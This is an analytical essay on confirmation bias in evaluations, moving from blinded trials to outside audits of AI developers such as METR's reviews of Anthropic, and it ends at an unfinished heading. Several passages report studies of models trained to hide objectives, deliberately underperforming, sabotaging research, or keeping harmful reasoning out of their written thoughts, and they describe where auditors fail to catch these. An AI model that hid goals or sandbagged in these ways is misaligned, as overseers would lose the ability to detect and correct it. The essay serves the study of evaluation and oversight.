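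The later MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), seems to contradict this. It compared trials that had blinded assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not. Across 397 trials whose outcomes depended on the assessor's judgment, the ratio of estimated treatment effects was 1.01 (95% interval 0.86 to 1.18), which is almost no average difference. The outcomes that needed the most judgment did not show more bias either.

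*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) later reviewed both kinds of comparison. A ratio below 1 means unblinded assessors made treatments look better.

| Source | What was compared | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues | Two kinds of assessor in the same trial | 21 | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) |
| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials | 397 | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) |
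| Pitre and colleagues | Two kinds of assessor in the same trial | 83 | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) |

The first two results can both be right. Hróbjartsson's team compared judgments of the same patients, while Moustgaard's compared trials whose researchers had chosen whether to blind the assessors. Suppose that in half of all trials the assessors have strong hopes for the new treatment and would exaggerate its effect by 30% if they knew who had received it, and that in the other half they are neutral. If researchers recognise the risk and blind only the hopeful assessors, comparing the two halves will show no difference, even though blinding has prevented a large bias.

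Nobody has shown that other differences between the trials hid an effect of blinding, and there is some evidence against it. Trials with blinded assessors tended to be better designed in other ways, which should have made the unblinded trials look more biased. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for several of these design features one at a time, and the result barely changed.

An average ratio close to 1 can also hide substantial biases that point in different directions in individual trials. The ratios in Hróbjartsson's 21 trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. One extreme result in the opposite direction came from a trial comparing a new pill with an established intravenous version of the same drug, where the assessors probably expected the older treatment to do better.

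Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. The intervals from the two studies overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so an average exaggeration of 4% to 14% would fit both. Pitre's estimate from comparisons within trials, 14%, is at the edge of this range, and Pitre and colleagues rated its certainty as moderate. They rated the comparisons between trials as low certainty, and the only one that adjusted for other trial features, apparently Moustgaard's, as very low.

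Comparisons within a trial are the better test of whether knowing the treatment changes assessors' judgment, because everything else about the patients stays the same. They provide good evidence that blinding assessors prevents some bias when outcomes depend on judgment, but the usual benefit is probably much smaller than 36%. MetaBLIND is a good reason not to assume that an unblinded assessment is wrong or that a blinded one is sound. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that researchers keep blinding as a safeguard until someone repeats the study.

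An AI evaluator could run the same kind of comparison cheaply. Two groups of graders would mark the same transcripts, but only one group would know which model produced them and what score the developer expects. The difference between the groups' marks would show how much this knowledge affects grading in that particular evaluation, which an average from medical studies can't show.

### Hiding the result from the people who calculate it

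Even when graders are blinded, the analyst who receives their marks may know the expected total. Physicists deal with this through blind analysis, which Stanford News (2015) describes as altering the data so that scientists don't know their results until they have mostly finished the analysis.

One simple method is to shift the result by a secret number. Suppose earlier laboratories measured some quantity as 10.0, and a physicist's own data give 10.6. If she sees this, she may look for errors until her result gets close to 10.0 and then stop. If a computer has secretly subtracted 3.1, she sees 7.5 instead. She can still find and correct errors, but she can't tell whether a correction brings her closer to the other laboratories' result. When she is satisfied with the analysis, she stops changing it, removes the shift and reports the result, whatever it is.

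*Flexible Yet Fair*, an article on blinded analysis in psychology, explains that the method requires at least two people, a data manager who blinds the data and an analyst who designs the analysis. Both can work for the developer. Unlike someone following a preregistered plan, the analyst can respond to surprises in the data, such as broken tasks.

Suppose a model solves 52 of 100 hacking tasks, and the threshold is 50%. The team expected a lower score, so it checks the 52 successes for faulty tasks and finds six with a loophole. After it removes them, the score is 46 out of 94, or 49%, which is below the threshold. But six of the tasks the model failed were also faulty, because they had missing files. If the team had found and removed those too, the score would have been 46 out of 88, or 52%. A reviewer who inspected all 100 tasks without knowing which ones the model had solved would have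 had no reason to look harder at the successes.

Blinding stops people from choosing an analysis because they like its result, but it doesn't show which analysis is right. Silberzahn and Uhlmann (2015) gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The teams rated one another's methods before they saw the results, but did not agree on which was best.

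MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) expect two obstacles to wider use of blinding. It can be hard to disguise data without destroying what the analyst needs to see, and researchers have little incentive to adopt a method that makes it harder to get the result they want. They also say researchers should test how well blinding works. Physicists' long use of the method shows it is practical, but does not measure how much bias it prevents.

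### Remedies for someone who already knows the answer

People can't hide from themselves what they already know, so a lone evaluator needs a different remedy. One is to "consider the opposite", which Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested in experiments cited by MacCoun and Perlmutter. The experiments used two tasks much like ones described earlier, judging new evidence on a social issue and testing an impression of someone's personality. Telling people to consider the opposite possibility reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and so did materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious.

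Telling people to be fair will probably not change their behavior much if they think they already are. Asking them to consider the opposite gives them something specific to do. An evaluator whose model scored 45 could ask, "If it had scored 55, would I have accepted this harness and this list of broken tasks?" Telling people to try to refute their own hypothesis did little in Poletiek's experiment. Considering the opposite differs from that instruction because it gives people a second hypothesis to work with, as people had when they were asked to find rules for both DAX and MED.

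The analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an evaluator fills in a grid of explanations and evidence, made no significant difference in Otzipka and Volbert's trial, perhaps because the evaluator still decides what to write in every box. Suppose an evaluator is considering two explanations for a low score, a weak model and a faulty harness. A transcript in which the model repeats a completed step fits the first explanation if the model was confused, and the second if the harness had deleted its notes. An evaluator who expects a weak model will tend to mark the transcript as evidence against a faulty harness. If 20 transcripts show the same thing, the evaluator may count the same mistake as 20 pieces of evidence, and the finished grid will still look thorough.

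Other remedies that leave the answer in view have also had mixed results. Warning model judges about earlier verdicts made them ignore good corrections as well as bad ones, and showing people arguments for both sides didn't make them more accurate overall. These remedies are a weak substitute for blinding, but they take almost no effort, so they are worth using when blinding is impossible.

### AI auditors who look for a planted flaw

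AI researchers have tested blinded auditors by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. For example, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

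The auditors' level of access can greatly affect what they find. With black-box access, they can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, while white-box access also lets them examine its internal workings. Sheshadri and colleagues also describe an exercise by Taylor and colleagues (2025) in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

Human audits are hard to repeat, because nobody can be blinded again after learning the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and trained the models not to admit to them. The auditor questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It always had ordinary chat access,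 and the researchers varied what else it had:

| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program, Petri | 30.9% |
| A way to alter the model's internal state to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tools needed only black-box access. One hidden behaviour was to give purely positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and normal feedback to everyone else. The auditor rarely found this by chatting with the model. Another tool made the model write the user's side of conversations. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the auditor to compare how it treated people from different companies. With this tool, the auditor found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

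White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the hardest. Outside evaluators may still need white-box access. Taylor's exercise suggests that they do, and a more capable auditor might use the same tools better. But access won't help an evaluator much without the time and skill to use it.

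The Petri result bears most directly on whether an evaluator's expectations affect its findings. The summaries contained real evidence and helped the auditor find some behaviours. With them, it noticed in 41 of 64 runs that a model gave in to users who were wrong, compared with 17 runs without them. But it noticed in only 37 runs that a model withheld information from people who might harm animals, compared with 60 without the summaries. When the auditor had read the summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often, and in half of the runs it used those questions to test ideas from Petri, such as that the model was trying to preserve itself. Without the summaries, it almost never raised that idea.

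An outside evaluator who starts by reading the developer's report may be narrowing their search in the same way. A possible remedy, based on sequential unmasking, is to have the auditor investigate alone before reading the summaries. The auditor might then keep most of its own discoveries and add Petri's, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this.

### Auditors who don't know whether there is a flaw

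The auditors in these exercises knew that the model had a flaw, though not what it was. Someone evaluating a new model doesn't know whether it has one. Success at finding planted flaws therefore doesn't show how often auditors would report a flaw in a model that has none, or how far to trust them when they report finding nothing.

Suppose the auditor from *AuditBench* could report that a model was sound, never raised a false alarm, and found hidden flaws 35.5% of the time. It would give a clean report to every sound model and to 64.5% of flawed ones, so a clean report would be only about 1.6 times as likely for a sound model as for a flawed one. If the model was equally likely to be sound or flawed before the audit, a clean report would raise the probability that it is sound from 50% to 61%. With the best tool's success rate of 58%, the probability would rise to only 70%.

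Some later tests leave open whether there is anything to find. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tells an auditor model that the model it is investigating might have one hidden behaviour or none. But it also tells the auditor to report "no hidden quirk" only under strict conditions, and to commit to the most likely behaviour even if the evidence is weak, so the auditor still leans towards finding something.

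Evaluators who have no expected answer can still fail to find the right one. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) tested human auditors on 22 records of research projects, 12 of which contained deliberate sabotage. After 90 minutes, the auditors estimated the probability that their project was sabotaged. When a random audit of a sabotaged project is compared with a random audit of a sound one, the sabotaged project has the higher estimate about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% interval runs from 37% to 77%, so the auditors may have done no better than chance. They also missed 74% of the opportunities to identify how the sabotage worked.

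It can also be unclear whether an auditor has failed. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models released with *AuditBench* and found that only seven clearly showed their intended behaviour. An auditor who found nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been right. Sheshadri's success rates come from a larger set of models, all of which showed their intended behaviours more than the original model did, so this problem probably affects those rates less.

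### Sequential unmasking at the danger threshold

An outside evaluator could use sequential unmasking in the earlier example, where the developer's policy bars the release of a model that solves at least 50% of its hacking tasks. The model can solve 60%, but the developer reports 45% because its harness loses the model's notes.

At first, a coordinator tells the evaluator how to run the model, which tools help it, and exactly what the threshold means, but withholds the developer's score, the previous model's score, the draft safety report and the launch date. An evaluator who lacks practical advice will get less out of the model, and that loss could easily outweigh the benefit of blinding. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving outside testers a list of known weaknesses in the safeguards, but the coordinator could withhold this list until the testers have finished their own first search.

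The evaluator then chooses its tasks, builds its harness and decides what would make it stop testing. Someone who can't see the results decides which tasks are broken. The graders get the transcripts without the model's name, mixed with transcripts from two models whose abilities are already known, one weaker and one stronger. The graders can't easily tell which model is being evaluated, and their marks for the two known models show how accurate their grading is.

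Suppose the evaluator gets 56%. It records this score, its confidence and its reasons, and deposits a dated copy with a third party before opening the developer's report, which gives 45%. If it had known the developer's score from the start, it might have searched its successes for loopholes until the two scores were closer. Instead, both scores are on record, and the two teams have to explain an 11-point gap. They have a good chance of finding the lost notes when they compare harnesses. If the evaluator changes its conclusion, readers can see the original score and judge whether the reason is convincing.

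The procedure would achieve much less if the evaluator had borrowed the developer's harness, because the same fault would have lowered both scores. Evaluators can often guess what the developer hopes for, and assessors who work inside the company will hear what its staff expect. Blinding works better for smaller judgments, such as whether one transcript shows a successful attack, because a grader who doesn't know which model produced it can't tell which verdict the developer would prefer. An evaluator with only four days might not have time for the whole procedure, but could still blind the grading and record its own score before reading the developer's.

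## What happened when outsiders checked AI developers' claims

When an outside evaluator and a developer report different results, bias is only one possible reason. They may also have used different harnesses, tested different versions of a model, seen different data or defined the question differently.

A harness alone can make a very large difference to a model's score. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of interactive puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7% with a harness that works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model and the evaluator were the same, so the harness almost certainly explains the 37-point gap. If OpenAI had published the higher score and an outsider the lower one, many readers would have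 suspected OpenAI of bias.

The lower score is better for comparing models on equal terms, while the higher one better shows what this model can do with tools that suit it. The higher score usually matters more for a danger threshold, because an attacker can also look for the best tools.

OpenAI and the research organisation Epoch AI published different scores for OpenAI's o3 model on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. A gap like that can't show that the developer was biased unless both sides tested the same version of the model with the same tools on the same problems.

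Developers can also get higher scores by choosing among versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies that test many private variants of a model and publish only the best result. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and chance typically moves each score by about five points. The highest score will be about eight points too high on average, so an outsider who retests that variant should expect a score lower by about that much, even if neither side made a mistake.

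When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, each company used its own tests. If a model did worse when the rival company tested it, the rival might have been less forgiving or used harder tests. To find out which, both companies would have to run both sets of tests on both companies' models. If a company's models always did better when it ran the tests itself, it might be biased, or it might just know how to get the best results from them.

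### How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

The most thorough recent check of a developer's claim concerns the pace of research at Anthropic, which increasingly uses its own models to build the next ones. In its August 2026 risk report, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It had become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate, meaning they no longer measured all the improvement in its models. In September, a system card (a developer's document on a new model's abilities and risks) reported no sustained doubling of research speed attributable to AI.

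METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the time of roughly 2.5 METR employees. METR staff interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

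METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test results into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure could range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

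Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave a much higher figure in informal polls, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and one person's gain is not the whole company's. Infobae also gives a figure of 1.7 from Anthropic's system card for a model called Haiku 5.5.

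| What the figure describes | Estimate |
|---|---|
| How much more productive staff felt with the best internal model | About 12 times |
| Growth in Anthropic's test scores since October 2025, compared with before (METR) | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, across METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Acceleration in the Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
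| Speed of research with AI compared with no AI (Anthropic, August) | Under 2 times |

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 arose because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express gives training dates for three such models, the last of which finished in September or October. Anyone who relied on public models, or did the same calculation in the summer, would have got a different answer even without bias.

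Other figures in the table are harder to reconcile. Bot Mutiny suggests that the drop to 1.4 could mean either that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. If the earlier scores were too low, METR's main figure is too high. For example, if the index rose 10 points in an earlier year and 20 in the latest one, progress appears to be twice as fast. If the earlier models really improved by 14 points, it is only about 1.4 times as fast.

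### Whether METR and Anthropic disagreed

METR and Anthropic were answering different questions when they reported "about twice as fast" and "no sustained twofold acceleration." METR's headline figure compares the current pace of improvement with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, whatever caused the change. Anthropic's finding concerned only acceleration due to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, but it estimated that AI accounted for only about 80% of the change.

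Those two estimates can be combined. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, the increase is 1, of which AI accounts for 0.8. Without that extra help the pace would have been 1.2, so AI multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. More generally:

**speed-up from extra use of AI = new pace ÷ (new pace − 0.8 × (new pace − 1))**

METR also said it would not be surprised if the true pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. The table shows what each pace would imply if AI still accounts for 80% of the increase.

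| New pace compared with old | Pace without the extra use of AI | Speed-up from the extra use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

So METR's central estimates don't contradict the September finding, and its range includes both answers. But AI was already helping Anthropic's researchers somewhat before October 2025. If it was making them 20% faster then, the total speedup now would be 1.7 × 1.2, or about 2. Whether AI has doubled the pace therefore depends partly on whether the baseline is research in 2024 and 2025 or research without any AI.

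The word "sustained" may also matter. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration and that AI's contribution grew later. A doubling due to AI that began in the autumn of 2026 would not have been sustained by September.

Whether Anthropic has crossed one of its thresholds can also depend on how one reads its policy. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that, from her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She could be right even if every number Anthropic published was accurate.

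Differences in harnesses, dates and definitions don't explain every gap between developers' claims and outsiders' findings. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that research was faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

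Here both sides had the same figures but differed in how they described them. "Less than two" is true of 1.97 but also of 1.1, so a reader learns almost nothing from it about how close Anthropic is to a doubling. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

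If the developer was biased anywhere in this case, it was most likely here. Someone who expects the company to be below a threshold will find it natural to report which side of the threshold an estimate falls on and leave out how close it is. But the omission could also be innocent, because a company whose policy refers to a doubling has a reason to say whether one has happened. Anthropic also described its doubts about its own estimate. The public could not see them in full, but Anthropic showed them to an outsider who might criticise the wording.

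It isn't clear which answer would have suited Anthropic. A figure under 2 might spare it from new obligations. But a high figure supported the argument of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was calling on the industry to slow down partly because AI was helping to build AI. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might like rapid progress or worry about its risks. A critic could find a motive for any answer, so motives alone are poor evidence about what went wrong.

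### How independent METR's assessment was

Anthropic did not pay METR, so METR's interests were independent of the company's in the most important respect, but METR still relied on Anthropic for access and free use of its models.

METR's expectations and methods were less independent of Anthropic's. METR had the company's private risk report, which included an estimate of just under 2, so it knew that figure when it reached its own estimate of about 2. It also worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. According to METR, they probably knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. Their help must have prevented many misunderstandings, but it also made it more likely that METR and Anthropic would make the same mistake.

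Most importantly, METR's and Anthropic's estimates both relied on AECI. If that index exaggerates recent progress, METR's figure of 1.9 and Anthropic's of 1.7 are both too high. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani explain METR's worry that progress might be faster only on well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Infobae mentions a further worry that progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast by comparison.

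After METR published its findings, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. His agreement is some evidence that those conclusions are right, since he could have disputed them. But it is much weaker evidence than agreement from someone who had used different data, because he and METR were largely looking at the same numbers.

According to the blogger thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. This is a reason to give the finding more weight, because a result that surprises the evaluator is less likely to come from confirmation bias. But the account is secondhand, and METR did not record a prediction that readers could compare with the result.

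### Disagreement within METR

METR published one main conclusion, but its staff did not all agree on it. Brinsa reports that most of the people who worked on the assessment thought the pace had probably doubled, and Chan and Huamani mention internal disagreement and uncertainty.

In an earlier case, METR's staff accepted the same facts but disagreed about what they implied. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. In a July note, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, argued from this figure that AI coding tools had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He said the conclusion and its assumptions were his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed.

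Coding is only part of research, so eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. In a simple model based on a common formula from economics, output grows with the square root of the amount of code if coding and other work are equally important and the amount of other work stays the same. Eight times the code then gives about 2.8 times the output. Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and no wordier. If half of the new code were padding, useful code would grow only fourfold and output would double. People who accept Anthropic's figure and this formula could therefore still disagree about whether output had more than doubled.

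Kwa estimated the increase in researchers' productivity, while METR's November estimate was of the increase in how fast models improve. Researchers could become more than twice as productive while models improved less than twice as fast as before, because progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take.

These disagreements make it harder to blame the remaining gap between METR and Anthropic on bias. METR's own estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on which reasonable methods were used to analyse the same tests, while its estimate of 1.9 differs from the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card by only 0.2. The choice of method could still hide bias, since a team that wanted a particular answer would have plenty of acceptable ways to get it.

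### What readers can't check

METR's full assessment was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence.

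This is a serious reason, because if the evidence shows which methods have made research faster, publishing it could speed up what worries METR. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports a statement in which McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said he thought Anthropic had made the right choice. He also promised a report in the coming weeks with the company's analysis of its speed and of where it stands against its safety policy.

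But because of the redactions, readers can't do the most useful check, which is to examine the same evidence and see whether they reach the same conclusion. They have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment instead, and that is difficult without a long record of how often METR has been right about similar questions. They also can't tell which flaws to look for, so they don't know how much to discount its estimate.

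Thezvi suggests that METR's public argument is only the part it was allowed to make and that the full case is stronger. The redacted evidence may have been what persuaded METR, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Another outsider with the same access might have interpreted it differently.

METR's conclusion about future progress depends especially on evidence that readers can't see. METR found no sign that anything, such as a shortage of computing power or data, would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it learned more, and it was not confident in its assessment. An investigation that ended a few weeks earlier might have reached a different conclusion, and a longer one might too. This is a good reason to give evaluators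 more time.

### Reviews that accepted the conclusion but not the evidence

METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In two reviews, it agreed with the company about the level of risk but criticised the company's reasoning.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by secretly undermining their users. Anthropic argued, among other things, that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks and couldn't reliably hide its reasoning when it attempted them. METR mostly agreed, but thought Opus 4 might not need to write down simple thoughts about a bad goal, so its written reasoning might not reveal them.

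METR also rejected one of Anthropic's reasons for thinking Opus 4 was unreliable. Anthropic had pointed out that people could trick the model with hidden instructions or with prompts designed to get round its safeguards. METR replied that this was very weak evidence about how reliably the model handles complex tasks. A capable model can be easy to trick, just as a skilled engineer can fall for a scam. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, meaning that a reliable model is about as likely to be easy to trick as an unreliable one. An insider looking for signs of weakness might easily have counted it as evidence of unreliability anyway.

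Anthropic changed its report in response to METR's review. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor issues and 6 significant ones, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. The drop doesn't show exactly how many problems Anthropic fixed, because some of the published issues were new. But counting only the 12 published disagreements would miss much of what the review achieved.

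A later review examined the February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomous work, so Anthropic based its argument mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

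Eleven participants gave the lowest answer, "unlikely", and five did not. Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with a survey that asked 16 people how likely it was that an AI model could replace a researcher. The lowest possible answer covered every probability below 50%, so if all 16 had thought the chance was 49%, the survey would have recorded 16 reassuring answers. The survey was also labelled as a way of ruling out a dangerous level of ability, and the heading above its main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought these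 labels might have pushed people towards lower answers.

Anthropic's follow-up questions resemble the mistake of checking only surprising results. Some of the five respondents whose answers suggested danger may have misunderstood the question, but so may some of the 11 whose answers nobody questioned. If a quarter of each group had misunderstood, checking only the five would correct one or two answers that suggested danger and leave about three reassuring ones uncorrected. Even if every conversation was friendly and fair, the procedure could only make the model look less capable.

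METR had no reason to think Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It found that one of the five had never directly said the model was below the threshold. The original report had counted that missing answer as a "no", which METR (2026) considered a significant error.

These problems arose when Anthropic wrote the questions, chose which answers to check and reported the result, not from a harness, a model version or different definitions. Every problem favoured the expected conclusion. This is the strongest sign of confirmation bias in any of these cases, but it is not proof, because people who design surveys badly for other reasons make similar mistakes and nobody asked a neutral team to run the same survey for comparison.

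Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's original evidence, but by then it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and people had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important field of research. This agreement is stronger evidence than McCandlish's agreement with METR's later assessment, because METR relied partly on different evidence, including its own test results, which a fault in the survey could not have affected.

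In its review of the August 2026 report, METR likewise accepted that the risk was low but questioned whether Anthropic's July models were still below the early warning threshold. Outside reviewers have also found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its models.

In the Anthropic cases, METR's findings about how the developer reached its conclusions were much more informative than whether METR agreed with them. A weak argument for a true conclusion does no harm the first time, but the developer will probably use it again, perhaps for a more dangerous model. METR's criticism also led to advice for later surveys, such as asking more people, using neutral wording and letting people answer "very unlikely".

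### Why these cases can't settle the question

These comparisons are all limited because nobody assigned the evaluators at random. Companies choose whom to invite, and evaluators choose which invitations to accept. Companies that are confident in their work may be more willing to let outsiders in, and those outsiders would then find fewer problems than they would elsewhere. If companies invite outsiders mainly when a question is difficult, the two will disagree more often than usual. In either case, the number of disagreements would not show how biased developers are in general.

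A proper trial would adapt the one in Gujarat. Researchers could take many claims about AI models and randomly assign each to the developer's own team, to outsiders who know the developer's answer, or to outsiders who don't. All three groups would have the same time, tools and access. If the outsiders who didn't know were right more often than those who did, hiding the answer probably helped. If the two groups of outsiders did equally well and both beat the developer's team, the benefit must have come from something else about being an outsider.

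No trial has randomly assigned AI models to be evaluated by either their developer's team or outsiders, and such a trial would need far more models than exist. If a developer's team wrongly cleared 30% of dangerous models and outsiders wrongly cleared 15%, the trial would need about 120 dangerous models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards. Only a few companies build the most capable models. Researchers could instead randomly assign smaller pieces of work, such as transcripts to grade or tasks to check for faults. That would be much cheaper, but it would test only part of an evaluation.

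Anyone running the trial would also need to know the right answers. The engineers in Gujarat could measure the smoke from a chimney again, but nobody can redevelop Anthropic's models without AI to see how long it would have taken. Audits with a planted flaw have a known answer, but we learn less from them about ordinary evaluations. When the truth is unknown, an outsider who disagrees with a developer may be correcting the developer's bias or making a new mistake.

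Published disagreements are also an unrepresentative sample. Developers and outsiders settle some of their differences before publication, as they did with many of the issues in the 2025 review. METR wrote two versions of its review of the February 2026 report because it expected Anthropic to correct the survey result. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of both versions but didn't. Some reviews may never appear. Journalists, however, are more likely to report that an outsider contradicted a company than that an outsider checked everything and agreed.

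Better tests would make these comparisons easier to interpret, but evaluators are running out of tests that are hard enough. METR's capability update of November 2026 shows that METR has this problem too. When models saturated Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, Anthropic surveyed 16 people instead. METR's later assessment had far more data, but it still relied partly on interviews and judgment to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. Evaluators who disagree about a test score can often settle the matter by rerunning the test with the same harness, but they have no equally good way to settle a disagreement about what 15 interviews mean. People's expectations have the most room to affect the result in judgments like these.

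## What laws and contracts require of outside evaluators

METR could study Anthropic's research because Anthropic agreed to give it access. Usually a developer either invites an evaluator or pays for one, and Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that the developer controls the terms in both cases. Some of them work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from stricter rules, but the contracts developers signed in the autumn of 2026 largely support their argument. Lawmakers have begun to intervene, but so far they have done more to settle who may act as an independent evaluator than how an evaluator has to work.

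### State, federal and European rules

California passed SB 813 in September 2026. It lets an organisation apply to a state agency for official status as an independent evaluator if it can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use one, so those that expect an unwelcome result can choose not to. The evaluations that take place may therefore mostly cover models whose developers were already confident. A companion bill, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

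Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to have qualified third parties audit them for catastrophic risk every year, starting in 2028. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version of a system that the evaluator examined. If they are right, yearly audits will leave some models uncovered, because a developer that releases a model every three months will release three more before the next audit.

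The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July 2026, would halve the interval between assessments to six months. It would require large developers to use an evaluator licensed by the Department of Commerce. The bill remains a proposal.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, specifies when an independent assessment is needed, as Koivula and Tlaie noted in 2025, so it doesn't call for one every time. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed in the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, and that its November agreements with evaluators support this commitment.

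In these rules, "independent" seems to mean mainly that the evaluator has no ties to the developer. An evaluator could meet a licensing body's independence requirement and still read the developer's conclusion before starting work, or use the developer's tests.

### Anthropic's agreements

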